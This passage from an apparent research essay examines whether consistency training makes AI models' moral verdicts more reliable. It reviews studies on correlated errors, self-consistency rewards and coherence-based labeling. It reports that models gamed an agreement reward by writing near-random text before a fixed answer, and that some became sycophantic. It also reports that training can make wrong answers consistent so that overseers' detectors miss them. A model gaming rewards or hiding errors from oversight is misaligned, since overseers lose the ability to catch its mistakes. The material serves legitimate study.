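On questions with known answers, researchers can measure how often a model's wrong answers match. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) drew eight answers to each problem from two sizes of the Qwen3 model, with step-by-step reasoning switched on or off. One of the tests was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions with four options each. If errors fell evenly on the three wrong options, two wrong answers to the same question would match a third of the time. They matched 61 to 65 percent of the time without reasoning and 74 to 77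 percent with it. Reasoning made wrong answers more alike in all ten comparisons. It also made them rarer, and the share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 37 to 14 percent on average.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, tested whether agreement predicts correctness using 265,000 answers from three OpenAI models in the GPT-4.1 family, with 50 answers per question. Higher agreement went with more correct majority answers in every comparison, but the rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model, GPT-4.1, agreed with itself at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the GPQA entries, and 48 percent of those majority answers were wrong. This was only about four points below its 52 percent error rate across all GPQA entries. Agreement was a better guide for GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step prompts, where the error rate was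 28 percent when agreement was strong, compared with 42 percent overall.

The students' records did not include the exact model versions, and GPT-4.1 is no longer a leading model. In a small rerun that recorded the versions, GPT-4.1's answers were again more consistent than the mini version's but no more accurate.

Asking other models the same question adds less evidence than the number of models suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models share errors far more often than chance would predict, and that more accurate models share more of them. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families on three sets of language questions. The nine votes contained about as much information as two independent votes, and the panel's accuracy was 8 to 22 percentage points below what nine independent judges would have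 reached.

Agreement across different wordings can be better evidence that an answer is right than agreement across repetitions of one wording. A model that favors the first option listed may choose it every time the same question is repeated, but it will change its answer when the options are reordered. Althoubi cites a test by Ding in which shuffling the options lowered the accuracy of the majority answer from 50 to 29 percent. Much of the earlier agreement had evidently come from the position of the options.

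Similarly, if an untrained model calls Dana's move permissible whether she, a neighbor or her father tells the story, the agreement is some evidence that the verdict is right, because the answers could have differed. The overseer can rule out that the model was only siding with the narrator, but not that it made the same mistake in all three versions, perhaps from a general reluctance to criticize people who look after their parents.

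### Agreement that training produces

Consistency training makes that test much easier to pass. The argument against trusting the result has two premises. Agreement supports a verdict only if it is likelier when the verdict is right than when it is wrong, and consistency training produces agreement in both cases. Agreement after training therefore gives little support. Let R mean that the verdict the model favors is right, and G that its answers to all the wordings agree. Then

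odds(R | G) = odds(R) × P(G | R) / P(G | not R)

Suppose that before training, the answers agree in 80 percent of cases where the favored verdict is right and 40 percent of cases where it is wrong. Agreement then doubles the odds that the verdict is right. If training raises the two figures to 99 and 97 percent, agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.02.

The formula is a rule of probability, so it is hard to dispute the requirement that agreement be more likely for right verdicts than for wrong ones. Even if every model with good values is consistent, consistency is evidence of good values only if a fair number of models with bad values are inconsistent. Similarly, a witness who has rehearsed a lie about a robbery can avoid contradictions as well as one who is telling the truth.

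Under the formula, if a model's favored verdicts tend to be right, its answer of "permissible" is still evidence that Dana may move her father, just as a single answer was in the calculation with copies. Getting the same reply to nine other wordings no longer adds to that evidence. A developer who advertises a low flip rate should therefore disclose whether the model trained on that kind of rewording, because the same rate is stronger evidence that the answers are right if the model did not.

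#### Does training make wrong answers agree too?

There is good evidence that training produces agreement whether or not the answers are right. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) includes a proof about reinforcement learning that rewards a model for matching its own majority answer. As training proceeds, the probability of the answer that was most likely at the start approaches 1, even if that answer is false.

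In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) had a mathematics model write 32 answers to each problem and rewarded those that matched the majority. At its best, the trained model did about twice as well as the original on competition problems it had not practiced on. With two of the three training sets, it matched a model trained on the correct answers. With the third, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, while the reward for agreement suddenly rose. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem.

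While agreement and accuracy were both rising, they were hard to tell apart. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop training, but a developer who trains on contested moral cases has no such set. The developer would easily notice a model that gives the same verdict on every case, but would have trouble noticing one that settles on plausible wrong verdicts.

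#### Whether right answers are easier to make consistent

The strongest reply is that it may be easier to train a model to give the right verdict consistently than a wrong one, because right verdicts have a common source in the facts of the case, while mistakes come from many sources. If so, a model's success in becoming consistent would be evidence that its verdicts are right.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) offers partial support. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with an incorrect one. A model that reproduced these frequencies would give the correct solution 50 percent of the probability. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment gave the correct solution 59 percent, measured against every error the problem generator could have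 made. When the incorrect solutions all followed one systematic false rule for each type of problem, the figure was 49 percent. Correct solutions did have a slight advantage over another false rule, which altered only the first multiplication, so a systematic error is not always as easy to learn as the truth.

These models learned mathematics from text and had no consistency training, so the comparison with moral verdicts is loose, but it does suggest which mistakes the reply covers. Scattered mistakes, each with its own cause, may well be hard to make consistent. But a model that always sides with the narrator, or never excuses a broken promise, can apply that simple rule to every wording. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* reaches a similar conclusion from experiments with faulty models, in which training tended to suppress unstable faults and strengthen stable ones.

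The reply would also need training to make right verdicts consistent much more often than wrong ones. If training makes 99 percent of right verdicts and 90 percent of wrong ones consistent, agreement multiplies the odds that a verdict is right by only 1.1. Disagreement that remains after training is then far more informative, because it occurs with 1 percent of right verdicts and 10 percent of wrong ones, and so raises the odds of a mistake tenfold. A developer with limited time should look first at the cases where the answers still disagree.

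Training also improves a model's verdicts when the majority answer is right more often than not. The trained model's answers then deserve more trust than single answers did before training. But the reason to trust them is the evidence that the majority was usually right, and a developer needs that evidence whether or not the trained model answers consistently.

### The lost warning sign

Disagreement between a model's answers is useful to people who cannot check them. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested models that carry out tasks in several steps. Taking the majority answer from three runs improved accuracy by at most two percentage points. Answering only when all three runs agreed improved it by 6 to 14 points for three of the four models, but left roughly four questions in ten unanswered. The models were consistent but wrong on 5.5 to 10 percent of tasks, and requiring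 agreement could not prevent these errors.

Consistency training makes some wrong answers consistent, so an overseer can no longer catch them by looking for inconsistency. Suppose a model is wrong on 20 of 100 questions, with inconsistent answers on 12 of them and consistent answers on 8. An overseer who sets aside inconsistent answers misses 8 mistakes. If training corrects half of the 12 and makes the other half consistently wrong, the model is wrong on only 14 questions, but the overseer misses all 14.

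More elaborate detectors have the same weakness. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) found that all four kinds of detector it tested struggled when a model gave the same wrong answer every time, and that such errors did not become rarer in larger models. Althoubi reports that a detector based on how much the meaning of a model's answers varies scored 0.88 on errors that varied between samples and 0.46 on errors that did not. The score is the chance that the detector ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, so random guessing would score 0.5. A more promising method in *Too Consistent to Detect* added evidence from the internal states of a second model, which often makes different errors.

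In Althoubi's tests, weighting votes by signs of confidence never reliably beat a simple majority vote, so a model's apparent confidence in its wording is not an obvious replacement for agreement between answers. In the smaller Qwen3 model, answers whose wording had a high probability were more likely to be correct when reasoning was off, but less likely to be correct when it was on.

Disagreement was an imperfect warning even before training. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) looked for problems on which voting makes small models less accurate because their most likely answer is wrong. Neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty over individual words identified these problems well enough to prevent the loss of accuracy. Disagreement is still worth keeping as a sign in ethics, where there are few others. A developer can preserve some of it by saving the votes from before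 training, or by keeping the earlier model and asking it about new cases. If the trained model answers Dana that the move is permissible, but the earlier model's answers were split seven to three, whoever reviews the advice should know about the split.

### Reflective equilibrium

Many philosophers also justify moral views by bringing judgments into agreement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes John Rawls's method of *reflective equilibrium* as dominant in moral and political philosophy. A person starts with considered judgments, the ones they make when well informed, calm and with nothing to gain, and looks for principles that would account for them. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, the person revises one or the other until they fit. In the *wide* version, which Rawls and Norman Daniels favored, the person also considers rival principles,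 the arguments for them, and theories on subjects such as human psychology.

Daniels added a condition much like the independence of witnesses. The background theories should rest partly on judgments other than those that already support the moral principle. Otherwise the person counts the same judgments twice, and the wider agreement adds no support.

Richard Brandt objected in 1979 that nobody had given a reason to think the judgments people start out confident in are credible. If they are not, making them consistent may produce a coherent fiction. This is close to Lewis's point that agreement among worthless reports is worthless. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened Brandt's objection in 2010 with the example of someone who judges that killing people at random is morally required. That person could be calm, informed and confident, and the standard method would then have to accept the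 judgment as a starting point.

Defenders reply that the justification comes from the process. T. M. Scanlon stresses that when people consider which principles would account for their judgments, they learn more about those judgments and may change them. He also says that carrying out the process conscientiously doesn't guarantee that the resulting principles are justified. Others compare the believer in random killing to a scientist with an immovable commitment to creationism, whose poor results wouldn't be an argument against science. These replies are reasonable, but they don't explain why anyone's starting points deserve trust. They also assume that the person really examines the judgments, which consistency training doesn't require a model to do.

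#### Revising a judgment and forcing a match

A reader might condemn Dana after reading the version that opens with two sentences on promises, then excuse her after reading one that focuses on the gas. The reader might then ask what made the difference, notice that the first version made the danger to the neighbors easy to forget, and conclude that a promise to a parent does not entitle anyone to leave other people at risk. That reason explains the revised verdict and applies to other cases, such as a son who has promised never to take away his father's car keys.

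A developer who trains on the majority vote changes the dissenting answers because they are in the minority. If two or three more wordings had gone the other way, the same procedure would have trained the model toward the opposite answer. The model may happen to learn a general reason, such as the danger to other people, because relying on it is one way to answer many wordings alike. It may equally learn to give more weight to whatever the majority versions had in common.

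Daniels, in an earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the subject, treated consistency among beliefs as a weak requirement. He thought acceptable coherence also requires some beliefs to support or explain others. A developer could get closer to this by training a model to compare its conflicting answers, identify the consideration that should decide the case, and apply it to further cases. The developer would still need to check that the stated consideration determines the model's verdict.

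The human method is also vulnerable to framing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman in which the order and framing of cases swayed professional philosophers, and neither reflection nor expertise reduced the effect. Someone who knows about such effects can at least look for them and discount the judgments likely to be distorted. It would be unfair to require a model to be more consistent than experts, but the experts' inconsistency does not make a model's trained consistency better evidence that its answers are right.

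### When coherence is part of the justification

Brandt's objection assumes that a moral view needs credibility from outside the process that makes it coherent. *Constructivists* in ethics reject this to varying degrees. They think a person's reasons for acting depend on what follows from that person's own standpoint, once it is coherent and informed about the facts. On this view, coherence is part of what justifies a judgment. The comparison with witnesses is therefore incomplete, because a crime happened whatever witnesses say about it, whereas constructivists deny that there are reasons wholly apart from anyone's point of view.

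Constructivists disagree about how much coherence can establish. Christine Korsgaard, who follows Kant, thinks that some moral conclusions hold from every possible standpoint, whereas Sharon Street, a Humean, thinks that reasons depend on what each person happens to value. Allan Gibbard posed a hard case for views like Street's: a Caligula who wants above all to make others suffer, and whose values are perfectly coherent and rest on no factual mistake. If coherence is enough, he has reason to torture people. In 2009 Street accepted that conclusion but stressed that such a character would be very unlike any real human being. Many philosophers take the case as a reason to reject her view.

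Even someone who agrees with Street would gain little confidence in a model from its low flip rate. On Street's view, what Dana has reason to do depends on Dana's values, and making the model's answers coherent does not bring them closer to those values. The fact that real people are unlike Caligula is also less reassuring when the subject is a language model, because developers can train a model to give many different verdicts. And constructivists mean coherence across a person's whole outlook, including how one value bears on another, so giving the same verdict on ten wordings of one case is a very small part of what they require.

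### What consistency offers apart from correctness

Consistency can be useful even when it isn't evidence that a verdict is right. If a model's verdicts don't depend on the wording, someone who tests it on one version of a case can predict its verdicts on the others. Pres and colleagues argue that more consistent models would be easier to audit, and that a model that consistently explained its own behavior could be useful in high-stakes work even if it were somewhat less accurate. They don't think that models should be perfectly consistent.

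Training a model to answer consistently helps a reviewer who has an independent view of the case find mistakes, because a single test shows the verdict that everyone receives. But it makes mistakes harder to find for a reviewer who relied on inconsistent answers to reveal them. Consistency therefore helps most when a company publishes its model's verdicts on a range of cases and people outside the company can criticize them.

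Consistency also makes it more likely that people in the same situation get the same advice. Without it, a model may approve when one daughter writes confidently about moving her father, but reproach another who describes the same facts apologetically or in her second language. That is unfair to the second daughter whichever answer is right. But if the move is permissible, reproaching both would be a poor remedy, because it leaves the first daughter worse off and the second no better off. Equal treatment also extends only to the variations the training covers, so a model can give the same answer to every rewording of Dana's story and still judge a son with the same history more leniently.

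Finally, consistency makes a model harder to manipulate. A man who wants his father to stay at home can reword the question until a chatbot says that moving him would be wrong, then show his family only that reply. He is less likely to get that reply from a model trained on enough rewordings. He may still get it with a kind of framing that the training left out, such as a long conversation in which he first gets the model to agree that promises matter more than safety.

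## Experiments on whether consistency improves moral judgment

Experiments can partly answer whether more consistent models also judge better. Two studies from 2026 used moral material and measured something besides consistency, and their results seem to conflict. In one, training made a model's verdicts steadier, but other measures of its judgment stayed flat or got slightly worse. In the other, language models labeled moral cases by looking for labels that fitted together, and those labels came closer to human judgments.

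### A model that graded its own arguments

Marius De Kuthy Meurers, Aaron Parisi and Bernd Bohnet of Google DeepMind ran the first experiment, described in *Consistency Is Not Validity*. They rewarded the model for good arguments because they reasoned that a model that argues well is more likely to judge well. The reward did not compare the model's verdicts across wordings, so any gain in consistency was a by-product.

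A larger model collected the training dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Pride and Prejudice*, and translated each one into logical formulas. A program then checked that a person facing the dilemma could fulfill either of two duties but not both, so that no compromise was possible. Of the 185 dilemmas, 156 passed. The researchers paired each of these with five ethical frameworks, such as utilitarianism and Kant's ethics, and told the model being trained which framework to argue from.

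For each prompt the model, a small one called Gemma-4 4B, wrote eight arguments and then acted as judge in a tournament between them. It compared all 28 pairs twice, reversing the order the second time, and named the better argument overall. If the winner changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. A statistical model turned the results into a strength s for each argument, using

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + ν · e^(sⱼ))

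where ν is greater than 1 and leaves room for ties. If ν were 1.5, two equally strong arguments would each win 40 percent of the time and tie in the remaining 20 percent. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length. Training then made an argument more likely if its score was above the average of the other seven, and less likely if it was below.

The tournament's results depend on the judge's accuracy, so the researchers also tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of human-written arguments that people had already rated. When the untrained model preferred the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5 percent of the time. It had no stable preference on a third of the pairs.

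Training considerably changed the style of the model's answers, which moved from weighing considerations toward stating obligations. "Must" and "should" became much more common, and "because" became rarer. The reward favored words of obligation, and the shift appeared under all five ethical frameworks.

### Steadier verdicts without better ones

The researchers then used three benchmarks that were not used in training. One of these, MoralChoice, has 680 ambiguous scenarios and 587 clearer ones, each with two possible actions. The researchers measured how often the verdict flipped when they swapped the order of the two actions.

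ELEPHANT consists of requests for advice about everyday conflicts. The experiment used 1,391 of them, each in its original form and in a version told from the other side. A model shows *moral sycophancy* when it sides with the narrator in both versions. The benchmark also measures how often a reply accepts the user's framing (the assumptions built into the request) and how often the advice is indirect.

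MORABLES tests whether a model can pick the right moral for a fable from five options, using 709 classical fables.

| Measure | Before training | After training | Untrained, with four chosen examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict flips with option order, ambiguous cases | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Verdict flips with option order, clear cases | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.9% |
| Sides with both narrators | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
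| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Gives indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | No comparable test |

Training more than halved the number of flipped answers on ambiguous cases. Moral sycophancy hardly changed, the model accepted the user's framing somewhat more often, and it did worse on fables. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues conclude that training can make a model more consistent under reordering without improving the moral judgment that consistency is supposed to indicate.

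The numbers support that conclusion, but moral sycophancy is also a kind of inconsistency. A model that tells each party to a quarrel that the other is to blame changes its verdict depending on who tells the story. So the finding is partly that consistency under one change of presentation did not carry over to another, much as Chua and colleagues found that training against hints did not make answers more consistent across paraphrases. Nor did it carry over to a different task with the same change. When the trained model compared pairs of human-written arguments, its preference flipped with their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent before training.

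The evidence that judgment got worse is weaker. The drop on fables is probably real, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 4.8 points, but picking the moral of a fable tests reading as much as ethics. The measured rate of framing acceptance depends heavily on which model grades the replies. The untrained model flagged 5.2 percent of its own replies as accepting the framing, while a larger model flagged 54.3 percent of the same replies. Both graders recorded an increase after training, so it is more certain that the rate rose than how much it rose.

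Verdicts may also flip less often partly because the model's answers vary less at random. A more decisive model may change its verdict less often when the same prompt is repeated, yet be just as sensitive to the order of the options.

#### Four examples in the prompt

The last column of the table shows results for the untrained model with four worked examples before each question. On MoralChoice, examples chosen to encourage the same verdict in both orders cut flips to 2.1 percent, well below the trained model's rate. Even randomly chosen examples cut them to 4.3 percent, so a low flip rate under reordering is evidently easy to get.

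The chosen examples made the model call 32 of the 587 clear scenarios irresolvable, up from 5. On ELEPHANT, examples aimed at sycophancy lowered moral sycophancy to 26.8 percent but raised framing acceptance to 29.0 percent. The researchers used different examples for the two benchmarks, so no single prompt produced both the 2.1 percent and the 29.0 percent. The figures therefore don't show that steadier verdicts caused the model to accept more framings.

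De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest a link between decisiveness and accepting the user's framing. A model rewarded for reaching a verdict needs a premise to start from, and the easiest one to use is whatever the user has supplied. This explanation is plausible, but they have not tested whether framing acceptance rises with decisiveness during training.

#### How far the result reaches

Two further training runs each changed one part of the design. One used invented dilemmas instead of the novels, and the other let training shape the model's private reasoning as well as its visible answers. Both runs kept flips within about one point of the main run, and both resulting models were about four points more sycophantic. The repeated pattern makes chance a less likely explanation. However, the researchers trained each configuration only once, always on the same small model, so they don't know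 how much the results would vary between runs or at larger sizes.

The model also always served as its own judge, and a different judge might have rewarded something better than a confident tone. *Does LLM Alignment Really Need Diversity?* (2026) uses expert-written rubrics for moral reasoning, which give reinforcement learning a standard that doesn't come from the model.

The experiment's larger limit is that it did not test consistency training. Directly rewarding a model for giving both narrators the same verdict would probably reduce moral sycophancy, because the measure counts nearly the same thing. The experiment does show that a flip rate can fall by half while other signs of good judgment fail to improve, so the flip rate can't be used as a substitute for them.

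### Choosing labels that predict one another

Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, used consistency differently. They asked whether *base models*, which have had no post-training, already contain moral knowledge that a suitable method could bring out without human labels.

The method, *Internal Coherence Maximization*, comes from Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*. It takes a batch of unlabeled cases and searches for the set of labels D with the highest score

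U(D) = α · Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labeled cases) − I(D)

Here xᵢ is a case and yᵢ is its label, for example "true" for the claim that some act was wrong. The sum measures *mutual predictability*, which is high when the model can predict each case's label from all the other cases and their labels. I(D) counts contradictions, such as calling A better than B and also B better than A. The weight α balances the two terms.

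Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Cheating on a software test is more harmless than writing correct code.
4. Writing correct code is more harmless than cheating on a software test.

There are sixteen ways to label these claims true or false. Ruling out contradictions leaves four, because exactly one claim in each pair must be true. In two of the four, only one of lying and cheating is acceptable. The other two each follow a coherent pattern. In one, honesty and correct code are acceptable, and in the other, lying and cheating are. The method selects the first pattern because of what the model learned about the word "harmless" from its training text, not because of coherence.

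Real batches have too many possible labelings to check them all. The search starts with random labels for a few cases, often eight. It then repeatedly picks a case, gives it the label the model finds most likely given the other labels, and repairs any contradictions. If the score rises, the search keeps the change. If the score falls, it keeps the change with probability e^(Δ/T), where Δ is the (negative) change in score and T is a "temperature" that falls as the search goes on. For a change that lowers the score by 5, that probability is 61 percent when T is 10 but less than 1 percent when T is 1. Accepting some worse labelings early on helps the search recover from a bad start. Developers can then fine-tune a model on the finished labels.

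Without the penalty for contradictions, the search sometimes gave every case the same label, which makes each label easy to predict from the others. This almost always happened when the task was to choose the more helpful and harmless of two replies, but rarely in a test of common misconceptions, where dropping the penalty made the results only moderately worse. Wen and colleagues therefore credit mutual predictability with most of the method's success. The penalty for contradictions, the part most like ordinary consistency training, mainly keeps the search from giving every case the same label.

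### How closely the labels matched human judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues tried the method on four open models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters. They tested it mainly on a sample of 2,024 items from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million crowdsourced moral judgments. A typical item is the claim that it is polite to quit a job with no notice. In all four models, the search's labels matched the human labels at least 81 percent of the time, more often than did the direct answers of the same base models or those of their post-trained chat versions.

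Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a benchmark that sorts short scenarios by moral theory. Agreement on everyday moral judgments rose from 65 to 86 percent in the smaller Llama model and from 67 to 96 percent in the Mistral model. The gains were smaller on utilitarian questions, where both models ended at 60 percent. The researchers attribute this to the difficulty of weighing consequences. Another possible reason is that the questions are subtle in a different way. One example asks whether it is more pleasant to play hide and seek with a little brother who giggles or with one who then naps without whining.

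#### What agreement with a crowd is worth

The search did not use the human labels, so it could have sorted the scenarios by length or by how upsetting they were. Instead, its results were close to the crowd's judgments. This is good evidence that base models have learned a pattern close to everyday morality, and that coherence helps to find it.

This agreement is weaker evidence that the verdicts are right. The Norm Bank is meant as a record of what participants thought, not as a standard. If a model disagrees with the crowd on 19 percent of items, the score doesn't show whether the model or the crowd was mistaken. The models also learned from text that people wrote, so their verdicts are not independent evidence of the same moral facts. The benchmarks overlap too, because the Norm Bank includes material from ETHICS.

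The cases are mostly ones where people agree. ETHICS includes short scenarios only if several annotators gave the same answer. One is about feeding a neighbor's dog expired meat. Success on such cases is a reasonable minimum requirement, but it is little evidence of how well a model would judge the case of Dana and her father, where people would disagree.

#### The human-rights test

Another test combined 38 statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 groups of people, which gave 8,094 sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". A model fails when it denies a right to a group or accepts a violation. On average, base models failed on 11.97 percent of the sentences and chat models on 9.85 percent. The coherent labels failed on 4.1 percent.

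This improvement is less surprising given that the expected answer for any one right is the same for all 213 groups. Once the search has labeled a right "true" for most groups, "true" becomes the predictable label for the rest. Mutual predictability therefore favors equal treatment, which the test counts as correct. It would favor denying a right to everyone just as strongly if the search had labeled that right "false" for most groups.

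Some of the failures may not be moral errors. For example, the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave any country, including their own, is true as a claim about human rights but false as a description of North Korean practice. All the models did better when the sentences said "should have the right", which turns a partly factual question into a moral one. A model therefore has good reason to answer the two versions differently.

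#### Missing comparisons

The comparison with base models answering directly may also make coherence look more important than it is, because a base model given no examples may not give the kind of answer wanted. In *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues gave base models examples with random labels. On tasks such as checking mathematics and comparing replies, this alone closed 53 to 93 percent of the performance gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Alizadeh and colleagues did not test random labels, so some of the gain on moral questions may come from showing the model the format.

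Coherent labels seem to improve a model's answers even when they are no more accurate. Wen and colleagues scrambled the labels from their search, making them less coherent but equally accurate. Models given the scrambled labels as examples did worse on new questions. We would expect this if models learn a rule from coherent labels and scattered errors obscure that rule, though models would presumably learn a wrong rule equally well from coherent wrong labels.

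The results may also be hard to replicate. When Shrivastava and colleagues ran the official code on one of the original tasks, the accuracy of the labels rose to about 75 percent, then fell to about 46 percent before the search had finished 256 examples. A user without correct labels to check against would not have known when to stop. Other researchers told them they had run into similar problems.

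Alizadeh and colleagues also trained a *reward model*, a program that scores replies during reinforcement learning, on labels derived from the search. It classified new Norm Bank items correctly 71.3 to 75.4 percent of the time, close to the accuracy of a reward model trained on human labels. The method can therefore replace much of the human labeling for this kind of material, but some accuracy is lost between the original labels and the reward model that a developer would use.

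### Finding only what the model already contains

The search can find a concept only if it is already important, or *salient*, to the base model. Wen and colleagues showed this by declaring that the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. No model could have learned this invented rule beforehand, and the method did no better than guessing. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical version of this condition, in which such methods succeed when the pretrained model's predictions are already close to the process that generated the data. For everyday morality, that process is people saying what they think, which also produced much of the training text.

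The most salient pattern may not be the one the developer wants. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several related methods, though not this exact search. When they added a remark to mathematics problems saying that some character agreed with one of the solutions, the accuracy of most methods fell by more than 10 percentage points. When they used the methods to sort political comments by factual accuracy, nearly all of them sorted mainly by political leaning. If interested parties describe the moral cases in a batch, the labels might well track what each narrator wants to hear.

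Canavan and colleagues also mixed mathematics with political value statements that have no agreed answer. A good method would have been confident about the mathematics and unsure about the politics, but the methods were about equally confident in both. A developer who relied on coherent labels for Dana's case would probably get a confident answer and no warning that the question was open.

#### One method, many moralities

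More than one moral outlook can be coherent. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, Mahbub, Pei and Feng (2026) used the same search to predict how particular groups, including American Democrats and Republicans and people in 13 countries, would answer survey questions. When given the resulting labels as examples, a model correctly predicted the political groups' answers to new questions 81.9 percent of the time, compared with 81.0 percent when given the groups' real answers. For the countries, the figures were 71.7 and 71.2 percent.

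The same procedure found one coherent set of answers for Democrats and another for Republicans. It can show what an outlook implies, but not which outlook to adopt. When nobody names a group, the search still produces a set of answers, most likely one that reflects the most common views in the training text.

The search at first predicted Nigerian survey answers badly. Mahbub and colleagues then supplied four real Nigerian answers, on the questions where the model was least certain, and ran the search again. Accuracy rose by more than 30 percentage points, to 70 percent, even though the coherence score fell. In this case, the more coherent set of labels matched Nigerian opinion less well.

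Training a model on examples from one moral theory can also teach it other beliefs from that theory. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) wrote four sets of principles for a small model. Three represented consequentialism, Kantian duty and virtue ethics, and the fourth told the model to defer to humans. They trained versions of the model on safe replies revised to follow one set of principles, sometimes using examples from only one safety category, such as harassment. These versions became safer in other categories too, and they adopted the wider beliefs of their theory. The consequentialist model, for example, agreed more with consequentialist statements than with statements about duty. All four sets of principles generalized to new cases in a fairly orderly way, although some generalized better than others.

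The spread of a trained behavior to new contexts can also do harm, even when every training example is good. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) trained models on replies that were right in their own context and tested them in contexts where the same behavior was wrong. On gender equality, the share of bad replies rose from 0.6–3.4 percent, depending on the model, to 29.2–51.1 percent. The models had become excessively invariant, repeating a behavior without having learned when it applied.

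### Whether the results conflict

The Gemma experiment and the labeling experiment studied different kinds of consistency. *Agreement across wordings* means that the verdict on a single case stays the same when the case is presented differently. *Coherence across cases* means that the verdicts on different cases follow a common pattern, so that someone who knew most of them could predict the rest.

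A model's verdicts can agree across wordings without cohering across cases, and the reverse is also possible. Suppose a model's verdict is that Dana may not move her father, whoever tells the story, but that a son may break a similar promise about his father's car keys, and the model can't give a relevant difference between the cases. Now suppose that when promise-breakers tell the story, a second model's verdicts excuse everyone who broke a promise in order to keep a parent safe, but condemn them all when the parent tells it. If a batch contains only stories told by promise-breakers, the second model's verdicts look coherent, and a search through that batch wouldn't reveal that they depend on who tells the story.

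The two results can both be true because the studies tested different kinds of consistency. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues measured whether the model's answers agreed when the options or the narrator changed, and compared that agreement with accuracy on fables. They did not measure whether the model's verdicts on different dilemmas formed a pattern. Alizadeh and colleagues used coherence across cases to choose labels, then measured agreement with people. Their human-rights test comes closest to a test of rewording, but it changes who the sentence is about, not how the case is told.

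Coherence across cases may also be more informative than agreement across wordings. Agreement across wordings cannot favor one set of verdicts over another, but mutual predictability can, because it draws on what the base model has learned about which judgments go together. More coherent labels are usually more accurate where the model has learned this well, as it seems to have for expired meat and rude resignations, but they may not be where it has learned this poorly, as with Nigerian opinion.

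Mahbub and colleagues come closest to measuring both kinds of consistency in one experiment. They asked a model separately about the two opposite answers to each survey question and checked that it accepted exactly one. Models that had seen coherent examples passed more often than models that had seen people's real answers, so coherence across cases also made answers to single questions more consistent. But on the questions about countries, the model that had seen no examples was already very consistent and often wrong.

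The starting points differed too. Some of the base models in the labeling experiment did little better than guessing when asked directly, so there was a lot of hidden knowledge to bring out, whereas Gemma had already been through post-training. Chatbot companies usually start with a post-trained model as well, so they would probably see smaller gains than the labeling experiment suggests.

If such a company did use coherence to settle Dana's case, the answer would depend on the other cases in the batch. "Wrong" would be the predictable label in a batch full of broken promises that people condemned, while a batch full of cases where relatives stepped in to prevent an accident would favor "permissible". Whoever chose the cases would influence the verdict, much as a developer does by picking one narrator's version as the clean prompt.

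## Whether sensitivity to framing is removed or hidden inside the model

Suppose a developer has trained a model until it calls the move permissible whether Dana, the neighbor or her father tells the story. The three versions may still have different effects inside the model. Just before it answers, a model turns its internal state, a long list of numbers, into a score for each possible answer. With two possible answers, the probability of "permissible" is

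p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

where d is the score for "permissible" minus the score for "wrong". If d is 2.9 for Dana's version and 0.4 for her father's, the probabilities are 95 and 60 percent. A model that always gives its likeliest answer says "permissible" both times, but a slightly more forceful version of the father's story could push d below zero and reverse the verdict.

The internal state can also change without affecting the probabilities, because many different states give the same d. For example, the state might encode that the father is speaking without this affecting the verdict. The flip rate misses both kinds of change, so a search for suppressed variation has to examine the probabilities and the internal state.

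### Verdicts that hold while the probabilities move

Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, looked at the probabilities. Their benchmark, FRAGILE, contains 24,070 choices between two options, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between a person's roles. Language models rewrote the scenarios in three ways that were meant to preserve the facts. *Value-tinted narration* retells the scenario so that one value, such as security, seems central. *Temporal framing* stresses the short-term effects of one option and the long-term effects of the other. *Vivid framing* turns an option into an action scene. Each framing favored the option that the model being tested had originally rejected, so the flip rates measure how models respond to deliberate pressure to switch.

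The researchers drew ten answers to each version and took the majority as the verdict. They measured the shift in probabilities as

|p_base(A) − p_framed(A)| + |p_base(B) − p_framed(B)|

and called it large if it was 0.3 or more. Crossing this with the flip gives four groups:

| | Shift below 0.3 | Shift of 0.3 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict holds | Stable | Hidden movement |
| Verdict flips | A close call tips over | Clear reversal |

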